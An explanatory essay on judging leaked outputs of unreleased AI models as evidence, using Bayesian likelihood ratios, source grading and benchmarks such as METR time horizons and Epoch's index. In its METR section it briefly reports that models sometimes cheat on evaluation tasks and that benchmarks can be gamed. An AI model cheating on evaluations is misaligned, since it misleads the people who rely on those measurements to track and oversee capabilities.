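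At that point people called the mystery model Fable 5.2. They switched to 5.5 after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, because they assumed Fable would follow the same numbering. If it was the model Anthropic released in November, the first name was correct.

The Tibo question shows only that something other than the ordinary Fable 5.1 was probably answering. In September, the model answering could have been Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released a few days later. To find out, somebody would have to ask Opus 5.5 the same question.

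Guesswork by posters can't explain why Anthropic's own page mentioned Mythos 5.5. Anthropic may have planned to use that number and changed its mind, much as it wavered between Mythos and Capybara in the draft that leaked in March. Or Fable 5.5 may be a separate, stronger model that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders couldn't distinguish either case from a page template that somebody filled in too early.

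The leaked price exactly matched Fable 5.1's, so whoever wrote the entry may have copied the old figures as a placeholder. In early October, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance that the next Fable would cost at least $50 for output at about 73%, which suggests they expected little change.

The game may also have come from Opus 5.5 or another released model, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly settled the matter. Some of the surrounding evidence was almost certainly fake. Someone posted a repository on Hugging Face that supposedly contained the weights of a Mythos model with 14 trillion parameters, and 新智元's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) put the figure in its headline. Researchers who examined the files found clear signs that some of the data was synthetic, as 凤凰网科技 reported a day later. A real rumor gives people a reason to make fakes, which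 then look like confirmation of the rumor.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

Another leak from the same weekend proved more accurate. A user called Token Gremlin posted a Codex screenshot that attributed 19.8% of an account's usage to gpt-6.2-astra, which OpenAI hadn't announced. The menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) still described OpenAI's plans as unverified on 6 November. OpenAI then released a model under the leaked name, as announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

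The name came from OpenAI's own usage records, and several people could check it in their own accounts. It was also surprising. OpenAI had released other GPT-6.1 models but no GPT-6.1 Astra, so a hoaxer would probably have invented a leak about 6.1. Everybody expected the name "Fable 5.5", so people were more likely to use it without inside knowledge. A detail has a higher likelihood ratio when nobody would have guessed it.

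Suppose the probability that several users would see such an entry is 0.5 if OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.02 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 25, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 96%.

This calculation covers only the name. Token Gremlin also said that the model might beat Opus 5.5 in several respects, but the usage records provide no evidence for that. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) noted that people disputed whether some of the demonstration videos were genuine.

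The best evidence about OpenAI's unreleased models that week came from OpenAI itself, which on 3 November published scores on BenchCAD 2.0, a test that includes rebuilding mechanical parts in 3D. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, while a newer internal model averaged 0.875. OpenAI hadn't named the newer model, though many people assumed it was GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Putting numbers on the Minecraft clip

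On 1 November, an analyst might reasonably have started with even odds that Anthropic's next Fable is much better at making games than any released model. The record of past leaks helps little with this estimate, because it covers whether a model appears and hardly ever whether a leaked game was typical.

If the claim is true, a clip like notjazii's has perhaps only a 0.6 chance of appearing, because people with early access may be few or careful. If the claim is false, the chance might still be 0.3, because released models had been making Minecraft clones for months. CHIP Online's *Claude Fable 5 ile ilk günden harika içerikler üretildi* (2026), an article in a Turkish technology magazine, reported one made with Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June.

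The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 200 leaks like this one, the claim would be true in 100 cases and false in 100. A clip would appear in 60 of the true cases and 30 of the false ones, so the model really would be much better in 60 of the 90 cases with a clip, or two in three.

Now suppose notjazii publishes the code and prompt, other people run the prompt repeatedly on both models, and the new model keeps making good games while Opus 5.5 doesn't. If the chance of all this is only 0.05 when the claim is false, the ratio becomes 0.6/0.05 = 12, and the probability rises to 92%. The 0.6 should also fall a little, because even a much better model may fail some reruns. Lowering it to 0.5 gives 91%.

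Failed reruns must lower confidence in the claim if successful ones would raise it. With these figures, the probability of seeing the clip and then failed reruns is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 if it's false. The ratio is 0.4, which lowers a 50% probability to 29%.

The missing prompt counts against the clip only slightly. Suppose posters share their prompt 20% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it's false. A missing prompt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9, which lowers 67% to 64%. It matters more because nobody can do the reruns without it.

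| Situation | Prior | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it's false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Doubtful analyst | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Confident analyst | 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 89% |
| Clip certain to appear if the claim is true | 50% | 1 | 0.3 | 77% |
| Released models often make such games | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Code and successful reruns | 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
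| Code and successful reruns, very doubtful analyst | 5% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 39% |

Doubling the prior odds, doubling the 0.6 or halving the 0.3 would each double the final odds. But the 0.6 can't double, since no probability exceeds 1, while the 0.3 can fall to a tenth of its value or less. The prior matters just as much, but rethinking the same facts seldom changes it much. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on refining the 0.3, by trying to make the same game with Opus 5.5.

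If a claim is extraordinary, its low prior can still outweigh the evidence for it. Someone who initially gave the claim a 5% chance should still think it more likely false than true after successful reruns, though much less confidently.

The release of Fable 5.2 hasn't settled the claim. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in his review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that for most purposes the model "will not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5", but he recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A game that takes two hours to build might or might not count as one of those tasks. The wrong name also makes it a little more likely that the clip came from some other model. If that raises the 0.3 to 0.4, the 67% drops to 60%.

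### Why ten reposts count once

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that one would be no more likely to appear because another had. Ten independent reports with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, and turn even odds into 99.9%. If nine of the reports merely repeat the first, the probability stays at the 67% that the first report gave, because a site that copies a story will usually copy it whether or not it's true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.

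The GPT-6.2 story spread this way within two hours. At 8:49 a.m. Beijing time on 2 November, 凤凰网科技 published *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026), based largely on Token Gremlin's posts. At 9:38, 杨's *OpenAI新模型GPT-6.2 Astra曝光* (2026) repeated it almost word for word. At 10:39, 金融界's *OpenAI的GPT-6.2 Astra被曝在Codex测试，Anthropic的Claude新模型曝光* (2026) cited the first article. A reader who saw all three might have counted them as three separate confirmations.

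The users who found the entry in their own accounts did add evidence. The new model's share of usage differed between accounts, so they weren't all passing around one screenshot. But they all relied on the same OpenAI page. If there was a 2% chance that the page was showing everyone a wrong name, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 50, however many users reported the entry.

The Fable clips had fewer sources than it seemed. Many of the claims since September came from Chetaslua and notjazii, and most of the excitement over the animated film came from large accounts reacting to Chetaslua's post. An analyst should trace each report to the person who saw something first-hand, and count those people. Even then, two people who talk to each other before posting don't count as two full sources.

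### The Admiralty code

Intelligence analysts have long rated the quality of a source separately from the quality of the information it reports. The Admiralty code, versions of which NATO countries still use, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
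| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The separation is useful because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right. Anthropic's website is a highly reliable source on Anthropic's product names, so it gets an A, but Anthropic's next model wasn't called Mythos 5.5. The Minecraft clip might be a C3, because notjazii follows Claude models closely and the game is plausible, but nobody has confirmed its origin. The supposed Mythos weights might be an F5, because the uploader is unknown and the files show signs of fabrication.

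A source can also deserve different letters for different kinds of claim, such as a B for model names and a D for attributing drawings.

Research on the code is not very encouraging. *Quantitative interpretation of two qualitative scales used to rate military intelligence* (Samet, 1975) asked US Army officers to translate the grades into probabilities and found that they understood the same grades quite differently. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel et al., 2023) reports two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged how likely information was to be accurate for every combination of letter and number.

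The analysts gave higher probabilities to better grades. But when the letter and the number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, the analysts agreed less with each other and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. This is a problem because keeping the grades separate should help most in those cases. The samples were small, but they consisted of professionals.

The code doesn't convert neatly into Bayes' rule either. Analysts often judge credibility by asking whether a report fits what they already know, but their prior already includes that knowledge. Someone who starts with a high prior because Anthropic's models have been improving quickly, and then gives the clip a good credibility number for the same reason, counts the same fact twice. It's safer to use the reliability letter as one guide to how often such a source would post a misleading clip, and to explain the choice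 in a sentence. "C, because notjazii has followed these tests since September but has never published logs" is more useful to the next analyst than "C" alone.

### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection is that the analyst made up the numbers. Nobody has measured how often impressive Minecraft clips appear before launches of models that turn out to be ordinary, so two sensible people could easily disagree about every figure. Suppose one starts at 30% and gives the clip a probability of 0.5 whether or not the capability is real. That person stays at 30%. The other starts at 60%, gives the clip a probability of 0.8 if the capability is real and 0.15 if it isn't, and ends up at 89%.

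An analyst can also reach almost any answer by adjusting the inputs, perhaps unknowingly, until the result looks right. The chance of seeing a clip if the claim is false has to account for every other explanation, including ones the analyst hasn't thought of. In March 2026, people trying to identify Hunter Alpha could have assigned careful probabilities to DeepSeek and its best-known rivals without considering Xiaomi.

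These are good reasons to distrust a result like 67.3%, but weaker reasons to give up the calculation, because someone who watches the clip and says "this looks real" has made the same guesses without writing them down. Once the two people above write down their figures, they can see where they differ. They can settle part of their disagreement about 0.5 and 0.15 by giving Opus 5.5 a similar prompt twenty times, whereas they might never settle an argument about whether the clip "looks real".

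Written probabilities also let analysts check their record. If an analyst gives a 70% probability to each of 50 such claims and only 20 come true, the analyst is too trusting and can correct for it.

There is some evidence that numerical probabilities are worth the trouble. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the coarser categories that phrases such as "likely" imply, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate. But those questions had clear answers by a set date, while many claims about leaks are never settled, so the same precision may not be justified here.

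A verbal range is better when the analyst can't defend the inputs to within about a factor of two, or when the claim is too vague to check later. The words still need fixed meanings, such as those used by US intelligence agencies, which define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. By that standard, an analyst could have said on 1 November that Anthropic was "likely" about to release a new Fable. For the claim that it was much better at making games, the defensible inputs range from 30% to 89%, which is too wide for any one of those terms. The analyst would do better to write "anywhere from unlikely to very likely, because nobody has run the prompt on Opus 5.5".

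## What AI forecasters accept as evidence

Professional AI forecasters seldom try to quantify how much an anonymous clip reveals. They base most of their forecasts on evidence whose origin they know, and mainly debate what it means. Each kind of evidence requires readers to trust different people.

| Kind of evidence | Whom the reader has to trust | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests with published methods | The testers, whose work others can check | Slow, and mostly limited to released models |
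| Outside analysis of a developer's data | The developer for the data, but not for the conclusions | The developer decides what to share |
| A developer's own results | The developer, for everything | The developer can leave out bad scores |
| Statements by staff | One employee's judgment and motives | Often too vague to check |
| Anonymous outputs | A stranger, and everyone who passed the output on | Origin and number of attempts unknown |

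The order is only a rough guide, since an independent test can be flawed. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* listed Epoch AI's latest verdicts on benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One benchmark passed, three had flaws, and four came with too little information for Epoch to judge them.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs for the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method of measurement.

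1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that METR has chosen to suit it.
3. METR searches for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

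The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

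A leaked output can't contribute to this measurement, because METR has to run the model itself, about a thousand times, and publishes a horizon only once the model is public. The work takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every model. When it last updated the page, on 8 May 2026, it still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April.

METR also shares its data and code, so outsiders can look for mistakes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizon estimates were less robust, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally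 hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's time-horizon measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). This weakness soon affected the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecasts for software had been much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, not far above Cotra's original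 prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

Developers can also prepare for a test like this. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 stood. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI currently fits it to 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The basic idea is that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

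1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together, so two models can be compared even if they have taken different tests.

Some of these scores come from the developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. External results must come from official leaderboards or primary sources, so an anonymously posted score doesn't qualify, though it would if the developer published it.

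Epoch AI also left chess-style ratings from blind votes out of the index, because scores have to lie between 0 and 1. One example is the ratings of WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages and apps that models have coded.

Index scores can be published quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after the "Fable 5.5" Minecraft clip, and two days later *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it had scored a record 174, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1. Someone who ignored the clip and waited for Epoch's score would have waited ten days. They still wouldn't have learned whether Fable 5.2 is much better at making games, because the index doesn't test that.

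An eight-point gain, from 166 to 174, has no obvious size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. A forecaster can safely say that 174 is better than 166, but needs a further assumption to call the gain large or small.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

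Independent tests mostly don't cover unreleased models, so forecasters were delighted when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. OpenAI measured loss as log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

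In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the 13 models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

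METR's chart also shows OpenAI's unreleased model, but METR didn't use it in the calculation, possibly because the chart dates models by their release and this one has no release date.

People explained the same public numbers differently. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought METR should have started with a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up in 2026, and the fast rate won't necessarily last. Brockman's statement was useful here because it helped explain an existing measurement.

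Others doubted the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the chart's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of test text. The chart also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining. Kaplan lists this among the reasons for caution, since loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

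The loss broke its trend, but the broader indexes, ECI and METR's own MCI, didn't. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested this was because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

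### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. The early forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizons. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one author's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Impressions of a new model also influenced one of the inputs, but that model was already public.

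By August the group wanted other methods, because nobody knew what time horizon would amount to automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1. If uplift is 1.5 now and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months and 3 after a year.

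METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI and called METR's assessment their "single biggest source". In August, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

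They used several methods to estimate when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones.

| Method | Main evidence | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending labor uplift | Employees' own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extending automation levels | A graph that Anthropic published | Late 2027 |
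| Extending uplift per ECI point | Epoch's index and employees' estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Filtering the group's own simulations | METR's assessment of Anthropic | February 2027 |

The last method runs many simulated futures and keeps only those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the small share of simulations that match, and those may match for the wrong reasons.

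All this depends on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and said it was removing information that might help its competitors. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts, and wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) hadn't seen the full version either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, although the company had told investors only that it might do so soon.

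The same trend has a less dramatic reading. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost a year later. If so, its progress should continue at a steady pace, but if AI is speeding up the research, progress should keep getting faster.

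Developers' own data can also count against the fastest forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks their models complete inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Do any of them use leaks?

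None of these forecasters lists leaked games, drawings or other anonymous outputs among their methods and data sources. Their forecasts do include unreleased models, but they use measurements that the developer supplied or let METR see.

The closest forecasters come to analyzing leaks is guessing which models appear in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that these two share dates with public models and guessed that they were other checkpoints of the same models. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The scores would still be valid if dprkay's guess were wrong, whereas a leaked drawing is useless as evidence if the guess about which model made it is wrong.

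### How forecasting questions are settled

Forecasting sites have to decide in advance what will count, because people win or lose money or reputation on the answer. For a new model, they usually wait for its release. In Polymarket's 2025 market on the release date of GPT-5, the model counted as released only once OpenAI made it available to the general public. Under the rules, "a closed beta or any form of private access will not suffice."

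Under that rule, a thousand genuine screenshots from early testers would not have counted, and neither would a model that its developer had used internally for a year, however capable it was. The rule tests whether a product was released, which is easier to establish than what the model can do.

A question about "Claude Fable 5.5" could also have resolved "No" simply because Anthropic called its new model 5.2, unless the rules allowed for a name change.

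Polymarket's 2025 markets on which company had the best model were settled by Arena's leaderboard at a set time. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically, which is arbitrary but prevents disputes. Anonymous models don't appear on the public leaderboard, so they couldn't win, but traders could still use them to guess what would appear there before the deadline. A leak can therefore move the price of a bet without affecting the payout, which gives a dishonest trader a reason to fake one.

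Other rules leave more room for unreleased models. Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without betting money, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Demonstrating a system that passes a list of tests would settle it, but so would a "confident credible statement by its developers." If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. A company could therefore settle the question with a statement about a model that no outsider had used, but an anonymous poster could not.

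These rules are worth reading before quoting a market as evidence about capability. A 90% price for "released by 30 November" may reflect a rumor about the launch schedule, and it would be the same however capable the model was.

### Outputs that anyone can check

A few outputs from unreleased models can be judged without trusting the person who posts them. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026.

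The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To verify the proof, a skeptic only has to read the few lines that state the theorem, confirm that they express the Riemann hypothesis, check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and run the kernel. Lean's community did this within a day and certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted five days later.

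The check confirms that the theorem is true. It's also easier than it would be for a game to rule out copying and establish a public baseline. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had published one, and there's no need to test released models for a baseline, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for 167 years.

The Lean file doesn't show who had which idea, how much the computing cost, or how many approaches failed first. Those facts don't affect the theorem, but a forecaster needs them to estimate how soon models will routinely do such work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician without Alpöge's knowledge might have gotten nowhere with the same model.

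The second example is smaller and takes much less time to check. Several widely used elliptic-curve cryptography standards depend on "seeds", long numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In October 2026 an internal Claude model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, as Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

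Anyone can run that generator from the right starting point and check whether it produces the seeds. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, ran it and got the seeds.

A coincidence is practically impossible. Each seed has 160 bits, so there are 2^160 possible values. If somebody tried every second in 30 years as a starting point, or about 2^30 attempts, the chance of hitting one given seed by luck would be about 1 in 2^130, a number with 40 digits. The number of discarded attempts can ruin the case for a game, but it hardly matters here, because a million times as many would still leave odds of about 1 in 2^110.

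Valsorda's test establishes where the seeds came from and makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. It can't confirm Anthropic's report that Claude needed less than half an hour, or show how much the people who posed the problem had told Claude. The same answer posted by an anonymous account would also have produced the seeds, but nobody could have said whether a model or a person had found it.

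Anyone can confirm that published game code runs, but people have written thousands of games, so a working game is much weaker evidence about its author than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

### Best results and reliable results

A model needs to find a proof only once, but most work requires it to succeed repeatedly, and its best result can be very different from its usual performance.

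Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Of the wrong answers, 73% came from misreading a picture, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

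A small chance of failure on one try can grow quickly over several. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. At 97% per try, the probability of five successes in a row is about 86%. Real errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so this calculation is only a point of comparison.

Leaks are selected in the opposite way, because the poster needs only one success. If a model builds a good game half the time, someone who tries ten times will almost certainly get at least one good game, but the chance that all ten are good is about one in a thousand. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would produce ten good games in a row about 90% of the time, but people who saw only the best clip from each model couldn't tell the two apart.

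METR's horizons involve the same distinction. If b in its curve is 1, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 1/99 of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of less than 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. The last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

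The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success differs from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A leaked success may come from a task the model always completes, in which case anyone with access could repeat it, or from a lucky run on a task where its results vary.

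### The case for and against admitting leaks

The main argument for using leaked outputs is that they appear earlier than official evidence. Drawings credited to Gemini 3 circulated 47 days before Google released it, and METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model even after it gets access. Official evidence has also surprised forecasters lately, as the AI Futures Project's 4% figure shows. If capability can jump suddenly, forecasters who count only finished evaluations will be among the last to notice.

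The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in policy on AI risks. Governments that act on early, weak evidence of a danger may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready. Anyone who sees an alarming leak faces a narrower version of the same choice.

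The dilemma is easier to handle when the precaution costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the claim is true, it's worth taking when the claim's probability exceeds C/L. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $20 is worth taking above 5%, while one that costs $15 to prevent the same loss needs a probability above 75%. A clip that raises a forecaster's estimate from 50% to 67% changes neither decision. It would matter only for a precaution whose threshold lies between 50% and 67%.

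One argument against relying on leaks is that people have reasons to fake them. Fakes are easy to make, and followers, traders and companies can all gain from them. Official evidence can also be manipulated, since developers can train for benchmarks and choose which scores to publish. But someone who doubts METR's numbers can count the 14 tasks behind them, while a leaked video offers no similar check.

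Leaks are also very hard to refute. If the released model can't reproduce a game, the poster can say that an earlier checkpoint was better, that the company has weakened the model, or that the real model is still to come. A forecaster who raises their estimate of a model after a leak, but never lowers it for any reason, will drift toward believing every rumor. With the figures above for the Minecraft clip, a week without any clip should lower a 50% estimate to 36%, but few people make that adjustment.

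Critics of AI demonstrations have raised similar objections for years. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis advise readers of AI news to ask what the system actually did, how robust it is, and whether they can try it on their own examples. Most leaked outputs fail the last test. Gebru and Bender, writing in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026), argued that AI companies' announcements in the summer of 2026 looked weaker once experts had examined them, and that some of the mathematical results were less original than they seemed. The proofs of November have made that part of the argument outdated, but they were convincing because they had been checked in Lean, which is a reason to ask for such a check.

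In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving fast, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. METR's November tests included some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the tests and wasn't surprised by the result. People rarely post a mediocre research proposal as proof of an unreleased model's power, so a forecaster who relied on leaks would see many generated rockets and volcanoes but almost none of the open-ended work where models are weak.

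The two camps may disagree less than it seems about what to do when a clip appears, because a forecaster can leave it out of the forecast and still use it to decide what to test next. For example, if released models kept failing at games like the one in the Minecraft clip, that would have been a reason to test the next Fable on games as soon as it came out.
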